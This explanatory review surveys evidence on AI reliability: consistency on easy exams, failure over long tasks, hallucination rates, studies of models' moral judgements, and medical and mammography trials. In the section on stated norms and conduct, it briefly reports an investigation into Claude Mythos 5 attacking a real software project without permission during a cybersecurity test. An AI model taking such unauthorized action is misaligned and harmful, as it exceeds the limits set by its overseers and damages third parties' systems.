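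The top five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but passed 85.8% of the families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of the families, although it led the general ranking in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The weakest model passed 18.6%. With only 136 families, a difference of two or three points between models could easily be due to chance.

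If Astra's mistakes had fallen at random across the exam, it would have passed about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶). It did much better than that, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a small number of families. It could sometimes solve even these, because Astra, like the rest of the top five, scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires only that a model solve each family at least once. Astra therefore falls between the erratic model and the consistent one, with a few kinds of question on which it is unreliable.

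A model can fail family pass^4 through either of two faults. A model that reads one neon sign correctly but fails on another layout may be brittle, while one that gives different answers to an identical prompt is inconsistent.

People did less well on the exam than its name suggests. Faisal reports that at least three of four raters answered each seed question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models made fewer mistakes per attempt. The comparison is rough, because the models also answered the variations, and because the exam excluded any question that two raters failed, which somewhat inflates the raters' average.

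The raters' 90.8% is also not comparable with family pass^4. If their slips fell at random, they would pass only 21% of the families (0.908¹⁶), but people's slips probably cluster on particular questions too, as they do in logic puzzles. Someone who sees the same question four times will also remember the answer. The exam is good evidence that models sometimes fail easy questions they can solve, but it does not establish that they do so more often than people.

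The scores also don't estimate how often a model makes mistakes in everyday use, because the seed questions were selected to expose weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues started from social-media posts about elementary errors by AI and then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts and reviewers found the failure absurd for such a capable system.

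The filter probably let in some questions by chance. Five models each tried every question four times, so there were 20 chances for a mistake. A question with a 1% chance of error on each attempt would still have passed the filter 18% of the time.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects another 23%. Because 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, these figures imply that prompts with an image were at least about twice as likely to be answered wrongly as prompts without one.

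More time to reason helped the models far less with images than with text and symbols. As with misspelled questions, further reasoning may help little once a model has misread its input.

### Failure over long tasks

Small error rates matter more when a job has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and every step has to succeed, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability

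pⁿ

If each step succeeds independently with probability p = 0.98, a 35-step task succeeds 49% of the time and a 100-step task 13% of the time. So a model can be nearly perfect on single questions and still fail most long tasks.

However, the formula assumes that nobody catches a mistake and tries the step again. Suppose a check detects 95% of failed steps and the model repeats those steps until they pass. About one step in 1,000 goes wrong unnoticed, and the 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 13%. The AI agents that wrote 43.1 million lines of computer-checked proof for Axiom Math depended on this kind of checking and retrying. Even with one error per million lines, they would have had practically no chance of getting every line right the first time.

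How closely real systems follow the formula therefore has to be tested. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord noticed that AI agents' results on programming tasks were consistent with a constant failure rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed is as likely to fail in the tenth minute of a task as in the first. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) repeated the analysis with newer models, using data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a person.

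Their measure compares two task lengths. A model completes tasks of length t₅₀ half the time, and tasks of length t₈₀ 80% of the time. With a constant failure rate λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−λt), so

t₈₀ / t₅₀ = ln(1/0.8) / ln(2) ≈ 0.32

The ratio was about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, as a constant failure rate predicts. It was about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, and 0.04 for people.

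A lower ratio means that success falls more gradually as tasks get longer. The solver is most likely to fail early, and the danger then declines. Mineault and colleagues describe this with the curve S(t) = 0.8^((t/t₈₀)ᵏ), where k is 1 for a constant failure rate, 0.68 for recent models and 0.36 for people. The next table applies their curve to three solvers that each complete 80% of tasks at some length:

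| Solver | Tasks a tenth as long | Tasks of that length | Tasks ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 98% | 80% | 11% |
| Models since GPT-4 | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| People | 91% | 80% | 60% |

The human curve is the best on long tasks but the worst on short ones, so a low ratio is not an advantage everywhere.

The length of task that models complete half the time grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Mythos, a factor of 240. The length they complete 80% of the time stayed at about a fifth of the half-the-time length, so Mythos would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about three hours. Mineault and colleagues conclude that recent models make fewer errors per step but are no better at recovering from them. They think that models since GPT-4 recover somewhat better than earlier ones because developers greatly expanded the training that follows text prediction.

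The human ratio is much less reliable than the others because it is based on two data points. People completed about half of the tasks that took 90 minutes and about a fifth of those that took 16 hours. Fitting the curve to these points implies that people would fail a fifth of tasks that take under four minutes, which is far outside the range of the data.

A gradual decline can also occur without any recovery from errors. A careful worker might get 99.9% of steps right and a careless one 95%, with neither ever correcting a mistake. On average, they would complete 79% of 10-step tasks and 46% of 100-step tasks. A single worker with a constant failure rate who completed 79% of the short tasks would complete only 10% of the long ones. The pair's average falls more slowly because the careful worker accounts for nearly all the successes on long tasks. A mixture of easy and difficult tasks would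 have a similar effect, so the difference between 0.2 and 0.04 may partly reflect who took the tests and which tasks they did.

### Missing self-monitoring

Mineault and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own work and change course when it is going badly. A person with this ability can finish a long task despite making more mistakes per step than a machine.

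Mineault and colleagues' main example is a programming job. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, ten times each, to build a web page for practising three chess positions in which the player can checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of valid code for a board with draggable pieces, but could not reliably complete the job. The most common failure was including an impossible position, such as one in which it is White's turn and Black is already in check. The researchers argue that a novice programmer might struggle with the draggable pieces but would at least check that the page could be used to practise chess.

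The models could have checked. In one case, the program had already loaded a chess library that could test whether a position was legal. The researchers also gave repeated feedback to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but it kept using its failing approach instead of the library.

They attribute this to gaps in the training data. Text records what people did and said, but seldom when somebody noticed that a plan was failing and dropped it. They call such mental functions "cognitive dark matter", because these functions shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. They propose training models on traces of the thinking itself, such as eye movements, recordings of people thinking aloud as they work, and brain activity. They suggest about 500 hours of data as a first milestone, and acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this would work.

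The chess example fits the researchers' account, but it also fits other explanations. The models may have treated a plausible-looking position as good enough because the request did not tell them to verify it. The researchers also did not test novice programmers on the same task, and they accept that later models may no longer have this fault.

Another part of their case is already out of date. In August 2026 they cited the ARC-AGI tests as evidence that people quickly work out unfamiliar rules while models struggle. GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games a month later suggests that a model can revise a failing plan, at least when it is shown the result of every move. The chess page provided no such feedback unless the model ran a check.

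### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A system that monitors itself well should also notice when it does not know something. Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions. A model can answer or decline, and the firm scores its accuracy separately from its guessing. The guessing score, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

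In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. When Astra did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than it declined. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate on the same questions, so the cause was not a lack of general knowledge.

The rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and has a rate of 59%, it gives wrong answers to about 24% of all questions (0.4 × 0.59). If it answers 90% correctly, the same rate means wrong answers to only about 6%. A model could also get a rate of 0% by declining every question, so a low rate is impressive only alongside high accuracy.

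The questions are also harder than most people's everyday questions. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong, so earlier rates are not directly comparable with the November figures.

A model that often guesses may still be able to tell what it knows. Many AI benchmarks give credit for right answers without penalising wrong ones, so a model, like a student taking such a test, scores best by guessing whenever it is unsure. Developers who train a model to do well on these benchmarks may teach it to guess even when it has some internal sign of doubt. To test this, researchers could tell the model that a wrong answer scores lower than declining to answer, and see whether it then declines the questions it would have got wrong.

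In AA-Omniscience, a model answers each question only once, so the benchmark does not measure whether the model's guesses are stable. Repeating the questions would probably expose some guesses, because an invented date is more likely to change between attempts than a remembered one. It would not expose a false belief that the model repeats every time.

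## Studies of moral judgement

A model that gives the same moral verdict every time may be responding to the wording of a case rather than to what happens in it. Moral judgement is harder to test than arithmetic because many moral questions have no agreed answer, so researchers compare models' answers with people's, or alter a case and see whether the answer changes when it should.

### Shaming and shaving

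In 2023, Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate 464 short descriptions of good and bad behaviour from earlier psychological studies. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.95, where 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated. This result encouraged the idea that models could stand in for people in psychological research.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that GPT-3.5 had done well because such descriptions were common in its training text. They took 30 of the scenarios and wrote a second version of each, with a small change in wording that altered the meaning. In one original, somebody cuts off an old man's beard to shame him, and in the new version the purpose is to shave him. They then asked 374 people in the United States to rate either the originals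 or the new versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions ten times. These are some of the average ratings:

| Original | New version | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | …to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Took a shortcut in a marathon to win | Ran in a marathon to win | −2.5 → 1.2 | −3.8 → −3.9 |
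| Shielded a partner from falling debris | Shielded money from it | 3.1 → 0.0 | 4.0 → 3.9 |
| Campaigned to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | …rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats | …to kill rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

GPT-4o-mini rated a runner's running as morally wrong. It distinguished rats from cats, but in most cases its rating barely changed. The instructions had told both people and models that some words would be surprising but were not errors, so there was no good reason to treat "shave" as a misprint.

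The next table gives each model's correlation with people's ratings and the average size of the change between its two ratings of a scenario. For people, that change was 2.20 points. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that its developers trained further on about ten million responses from psychological experiments, so that it would imitate human participants.

| Model | Agreement on originals | Agreement on new versions | Average change in rating |
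|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's ratings of the originals correlated at 0.54 with people's ratings of the new versions. A rater who agreed perfectly with the public about the originals and noticed none of the changes would therefore score 0.54 on the new versions. Both GPT models scored slightly lower than that, and Llama and Centaur only a little higher.

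The near-perfect agreement on the originals is also less impressive than it looks, because people thought each of these 30 acts was clearly good or clearly bad. The published averages imply that a rater could reach 0.99 by giving one fixed score to all the good acts and another to all the bad ones, without judging how good or bad each act was.

This fault is the reverse of ordinary brittleness, because the model keeps its answer when the scenario changes in an important way. A model that ignored a scenario's details would look perfectly robust in tests that preserve meaning, so a test of understanding needs both changes that preserve meaning and changes that alter it. Both faults could arise because the model tracks a text's form more closely than its meaning.

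Some of the new versions are absurd, including one in which somebody closes a lift door before an elderly mosquito can get in, and a model's errors on such cases are weak evidence about how it would judge real decisions. People also found the new versions hard to judge. Their average rating was within 1.5 points of neutral for 23 of the 30, while GPT-4o-mini's was more than 3 points from neutral for 25. However, the marathon and prisoner cases are ordinary, and people easily saw the difference between versions even though each person saw only one. The larger limitation is that none of the four models tested was among the most capable by late 2026. Newer models may well avoid mistakes such as failing to notice that nobody is being shamed.

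### When the answer depends on the question

Models are also brittle on moral questions. The Moral Machine experiment asked people around the world what a self-driving car should do if its brakes fail and somebody will die whichever way it steers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* used dilemmas of this kind and found that models changed some of their choices when the morally irrelevant labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)".

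A more worrying change is to reverse the question. People increasingly ask models whether they should confront a friend or blow the whistle at work, as PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* notes. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that most of the models tested leaned towards "no" in moral dilemmas however the question was put. Such a model can answer "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", advising one employee to stay silent and another, in the same position, to speak up.

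Cheung and colleagues also found that models had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning that they more often preferred doing nothing to taking an action with the same consequences. A model that advises many people could make their own omission bias worse. People did not share the models' leaning towards "no". A user can easily catch this leaning by asking the question both ways, and can distrust the advice if the two answers conflict.

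### Who gets the kidney?

In most of these examples it is clear what a model should have done. Cases are harder when several things matter and people disagree about how much each one matters. For example, in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of imaginary patients who both needed the only available kidney, and compared the models' choices with those of people in earlier studies.

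When two patients differed only in age or only in how much they drank, the models nearly always chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. Their choices matched people's less closely when the patients differed in how many dependents they had. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer dependents, while most people chose the one with more. GPT-4o also preferred the patient with more dependents if nothing else differed, but its choices diverged from people's when age and drinking differed as well.

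Dickerson and colleagues combined three attributes into eight patient profiles to find out how the models ranked these considerations. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The models and 289 people chose between every possible pair. All the models' rankings matched people's on the top two patients and the bottom two. For the four patients in between, people tended to give age the most weight, while many models gave the most weight to drinking.

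Some models also based every choice on a single attribute. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. Decision theorists call this a lexicographic ordering, after the way dictionaries sort words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties.

A points system with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose youth is worth 3 points, light drinking 2 and good health 2. A young heavy drinker who has had cancer gets 3 points and a healthy older person who drinks little gets 4, so the older patient receives the kidney. If youth is worth 5 points, the younger patient always wins, because the other two attributes add up to only 4. People behaved more like the first system. They generally favoured youth, but could choose the older patient when the younger one both drank heavily and had a history of cancer. The fault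 was common among the models, but two Gemini models ranked the eight patients in the same order as people did.

In another set of cases, one patient was the better candidate in every respect, and over 90% of people agreed on the choice. The models agreed with them, and disagreed with the majority mostly in cases that earlier researchers had designed to divide people. In those cases, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would be able to work afterwards, and less weight to how long each patient had waited.

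The experiment in *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) shows that the models' priorities differ from the public's, and that some models apply them very rigidly. It cannot show whether those priorities are wrong, which is a moral question. According to the paper, the human participants had no specified medical training, and a hospital would not settle its rules by polling them. One could also reasonably argue that a patient's drinking should count for nothing, or that a childless person has as strong a claim as a parent.

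### Indecision

The models were also far more decisive than people. In the simplest set of cases, about 17% of human choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for each of eight models. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar result for the Moral Machine, where larger models showed the average human preferences in an exaggerated, almost deterministic form.

Dickerson and colleagues asked each model the same questions 60 times and compared its answers with those of many different people. One person who answered the same questions 60 times would probably be quite consistent too, and we usually want a judge to be consistent. The researchers reply that a hospital would consult the same model repeatedly, so the spread of that model's answers is what matters in practice. This is a good reply if the worry is that one set of priorities would replace many, but it does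 not show that a model is less thoughtful than an individual person.

Offering hesitation as an answer is a better way to test for it. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people often chose it, but most models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models but much less often than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

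Reluctance to choose isn't always wise. Hosseini told Penn State that people may express indecision because "they don't want to accept agency", and a doctor who avoids responsibility in this way is not obviously better than a machine that decides. But when a model gives a firm recommendation, the reader cannot tell whether the case was clear or nearly a tie. A model that always picks an option would be more useful if it flagged the close cases.

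### What narrowed the gap

Dickerson and colleagues then tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new examples. They took 40 kidney decisions from each of 132 people, trained four smaller models on the first 30, and tested whether the models could predict the other ten. The table shows the percentage they predicted correctly:

| Model | Two options, before → after | With a coin flip, before → after |
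|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54 → 69 | 41 → 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 → 74 | 46 → 59 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58 → 77 | 45 → 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56 → 72 | 41 → 56 |
| Decision tree | 78 | 64 |

About 4,000 examples were enough to bring the models much closer to people. The models also began to choose the coin flip, which none of them had done before. But more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had not.

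The last row shows that the improvement requires very little moral understanding. A decision tree is a short list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether one patient is under 40, that a program fits to the data. It predicted people's choices about as well as the best fine-tuned model, without any understanding of what a kidney is for.

Instructions are an easier remedy than training, but they work unevenly. In *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, Roth (2026) describes a study in which Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim told models which moral principle to apply to trolley problems, the classic dilemmas about letting one person die to save several. GPT-4 was "outright utilitarian", judging by the total of good and bad consequences, and essentially ignored an instruction to follow moral rules instead. OpenAI's o3-mini followed that instruction faithfully but did not balance rules against consequences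 when told to. Among four models from other companies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people's decisions but did not fully match them. The models differ so much that a result for one may not apply to another.

### Advice that people prefer

However, there is a good deal of evidence that people like AI's moral reasoning. In *A moral Turing test*, a Google DeepMind project, 30 people and two early versions of GPT-3.5 answered dilemmas with a yes or no and a written justification. Another 153 people tried to tell which answers came from a machine, and did better than chance but with less than 75% accuracy. They did not prefer the human answers overall, and in particularly difficult dilemmas they favoured the machine's justifications.

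Participants were also less likely to agree with an answer if they believed AI had written it, whether or not it had. Telling them who wrote each answer will therefore bias them against the AI's answers, so a fair comparison has to hide the source.

Later models did better still. Schröder and colleagues report that Dillion and colleagues found in 2025 that people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than that of ordinary Americans or an expert ethicist. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* describes an experiment, begun in 2023 at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, that compared ChatGPT's advice with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's in his *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". People who did not know which was which preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time.

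When the Wharton researchers told Appiah about the result, he attributed it to the model's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" in its training. His explanation would also fit the results on shaming and shaving. An average of what people have written is a very good guide to a familiar problem, and readers will find it sensible, but it is a poor guide when one unusual detail reverses the case.

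The ratings are compatible with the failures because someone who reads a single piece of advice can judge whether it is clear and sensible, but not whether the model would have given the same advice if the facts had been different. Early versions of GPT-3.5 wrote justifications that people liked as much as human ones, but when Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of their scenarios, GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings of the scenarios shifted only about a third as much as people's did. The ratings of advice do show that AI can offer something useful on moral questions. A person who wants to hear the considerations on each side of an ordinary problem may get better help from a chatbot than from most of their friends.

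### People are inconsistent too

People's moral judgements also shift with how a case is presented. In the trolley dilemma, a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. In the footbridge dilemma, the person has to push somebody onto the tracks to stop it. People are much less willing to push somebody than to divert the trolley, though the number of deaths is the same in both dilemmas. The two GPT-3.5 models in Google DeepMind's study showed the same pattern.

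Changing the answer may not be a mistake, since many people see a real moral difference between diverting a danger and using somebody's body to block it. Changing the language is a cleaner test, because translation does not make a dilemma more or less serious. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* cites an earlier study of Persian-speaking students in which, overall, 27% chose to push a man, 34% to flip a switch and 39% to do nothing. Those who answered in English more often chose to sacrifice one person for the others, while those who answered in Persian favoured doing nothing. ChatGPT and Claude both chose to flip the switch.

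Human inconsistency weakens the argument that inconsistency makes models unfit to judge, since it would disqualify people too. But people and models are not interchangeable. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models and found that their judgements shifted with context, and that people and models responded to different variations. A supervisor used to human errors would watch for anger or self-interest, but would not think to check whether the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)".

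### Testing for moral competence

If a model can reach acceptable answers without taking account of what matters, researchers need to test more than its answers. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues proposed a roadmap for such a test. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes their distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. A test of performance alone faces what they call the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

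*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises another difficulty, moral multidimensionality. A sound judgement depends on weighing many considerations at once, some not moral in themselves, and on ignoring irrelevant details. Most tests avoid this difficulty by presenting a case with the relevant facts already picked out.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, break moral competence into abilities that researchers can score separately. Suppose a landlord asks a model whether to evict a tenant who is two months behind with the rent, and the message also mentions that the tenant has a baby, drives a red car and once complained about the heating. A competent adviser should be able to:

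1. pick out the baby and the debt as relevant, and ignore the car
2. judge how much each consideration matters
3. explain why it matters, for example because an eviction could leave a child without a home
4. combine the considerations into a coherent recommendation
5. notice what is missing, such as whether the landlord withheld repairs or the tenant has just lost a job.

A model that recommends patience might do so because it weighed the case or because patience is the usual advice. Scoring the steps in its reasoning helps to distinguish the two, and altering the case helps more. The recommendation may need to change if the baby is replaced with a goldfish, but it should stay the same if the car is made blue. Testing whether models ask for missing information is also useful, since most of those in the kidney experiments seldom did, even when asking was one of the options.

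Researchers still have to decide whose moral judgements to use as the standard for testing models. Kilov and colleagues compare models with ethicists, but ethicists disagree among themselves. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* therefore suggests testing for structural conditions that any coherent moral outlook would have to meet, before anyone chooses which outlook a model should have. This avoids treating one group's opinions as correct. However, a coherent outlook can still be terrible, so such a test could show that a model is unready to make moral judgements but not that its judgements are good.

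A model could also learn to list the right considerations in its explanation without using them to reach its answer. Models in the ConceptARC experiments may likewise have stated rules that they worked out after reaching their answers. Varied and unfamiliar cases make successful imitation less likely, but researchers cannot rule it out by reading explanations alone.

### Stated norms and conduct

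Models do not always apply the principles they endorse. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research on "moral hypocrisy", a gap between a model's abstract principles and its judgements of particular cases. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Banaji (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved problems that call for Bayes' rule about as well as people did. But when the models then judged the competence and morality of an imaginary person who had reasoned in the same way, they condemned that person. People also do this, but less strongly than the models did.

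The gap can also extend to a model's actions. In October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published an investigation into why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project without permission during a cybersecurity test. When asked separately about such an attack, the model often said it would be harmful.

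## Trials and operating records in medicine, driving and weather forecasting

Laboratory tests of AI may expose faults that never harm anyone and miss others that let users down, so researchers also have to measure what happens when people rely on a system for high-stakes work. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, driving and weather forecasting, where later events, such as an illness, a crash or a storm, usually show whether the system was right.

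### Altered exam questions

Language models now do very well on medical exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026), four models answered 793 questions from the Japanese national medical examination and scored from 95.6% (Grok-4) to 97.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). These scores predict little about how well the models would do with patients if the models reach their answers through shortcuts that work only in exams.

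In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for such habits by taking 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a widely used medical benchmark, and replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions, and the test used the 68 in which the new option was correct. In one example, the right answer had been "Reassurance". A model that had worked out that the patient needed nothing more should have rejected the remaining options and chosen the new one.

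| Model | Original questions correct (of 68) | Altered questions correct (of 68) | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 42 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 | 40 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58 | 33 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38 |

The paper's table and text number three of the models differently. The labels here follow the text, which agrees with PsyPost's account.

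The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar answer patterns. They recommend using them only to assist clinicians, under supervision, until the models can handle novel cases.

Part of these large losses may have little to do with medicine. Exam writers seldom make "none of the other answers" the correct option, so a model could have learned to avoid it, as an experienced student might. That would be a shortcut, but one specific to multiple-choice tests. Bedi and colleagues do not report a control in which the phrase replaces a wrong option, which would have shown whether models avoid the phrase itself. Many medical questions also ask for the best of the listed treatments, so removing the best one makes the second best a defensible answer. This may be why 32 of the 100 altered questions were left out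 of the test, and the single clinician who reviewed them may have missed other doubtful ones. No doctors took the altered test for comparison.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that exam scores overstated these models' abilities, but it does not reliably show how often they would misjudge a patient. Developers have since replaced all six models.

Gu (2025) reports that leading models kept most of their accuracy on medical questions with images even after researchers removed the images, so the models must have been using some other cue. Changing the order of the options also changed many answers. Some models gave medically plausible explanations for wrong answers, which makes the errors harder for a doctor to catch by reading the model's reasoning.

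Exams also tend to test the end of a diagnosis and not the beginning. A doctor starts with a differential diagnosis, a list of illnesses that could explain the symptoms, and uses it to decide which tests to order. According to HealthDay (2026), Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues followed models through successive stages of a case. The models were very accurate at the final diagnosis, when somebody else had already chosen the tests, but worse at the differential. That is a serious weakness if a model works alone, because nobody tests for an illness that is missing from the list.

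Rao and colleagues summarised each model's results in a way that takes account of such unevenness. They plotted its accuracy in five areas of clinical work as the corners of a polygon and measured the area. If the five axes are evenly spaced, the area as a share of the maximum is

(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + s₄s₅ + s₅s₁) / 5

where s₁ to s₅ are the five accuracies. A model that scores 80% everywhere gets 0.64. One that scores 100% in four areas and zero in the fifth has the same average but gets 0.60, so the measure slightly favours the steadier model.

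### Patients with a chatbot

A model can identify the right diagnosis and still fail to help the person who asks. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. These doctors agreed on the right response to each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

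Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a response and named the conditions they had in mind. Some had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group, which did not use the chatbots, had 1.76 times the odds of naming one that chatbot users had, which implies a success rate of a little under half. The models alone chose the right response only 56.3% of the time, and people chose it about 43% of the time with or without a chatbot.

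In transcripts of their conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their rate with the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary details. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

People also had trouble choosing among the model's suggestions. The model suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of them were correct. Of the conditions people finally wrote down, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

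People who are not doctors don't know which symptoms matter, so it would be unfair to blame their incomplete descriptions on carelessness. Doctors train in interviewing for this reason. A model that relies on patients to give a complete description lacks that skill, which MedQA does not test.

Some of the failures were plainly the model's. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received the correct advice to seek emergency care. Telling whether this was brittleness or inconsistency would require sending both messages many times. In another conversation, a model recommended calling part of a US phone number and then Australia's emergency number.

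Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these results. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on MedQA questions about the same conditions while the people using it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their success on a given scenario did not predict how real people would do on it.

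The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. The participants were also not ill or frightened. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users will benefit.

Medical training does not necessarily solve the problem. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with doctors, which Bean and colleagues summarise as finding no improvement in the doctors' reasoning. Bean and colleagues also cite two studies, one of chest X-rays and one of diagnostic problems, in which doctors with AI help did worse than the AI alone. A doctor who cannot tell when the model is right will reject some of its good advice. These results weaken the common assumption that adding a human expert to an accurate system makes it safer, although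 none of the studies measured harm to real patients.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In the MASAI trial, which measured what happened to real patients, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, a program gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

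The main question was whether this arrangement would miss more cancers. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are those that screening did not find but that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
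|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI was not much worse, and the researchers had defined "much worse" in advance as a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI narrowly passed. News reports that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, such as ecancer's, claim more than the trial established, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

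The evidence for the gain in sensitivity is stronger. Based on the published figures, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports a consistent result from an earlier analysis, a 29% increase in detection. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have been found within two years, interval cancers would have fallen by about 1.4 per 1,000, but they fell by 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have gone undetected for longer than two years without AI.

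Finding such cancers early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers that had yet to spread into surrounding tissue, which is somewhat reassuring. Longer follow-up is needed to determine how many women benefited.

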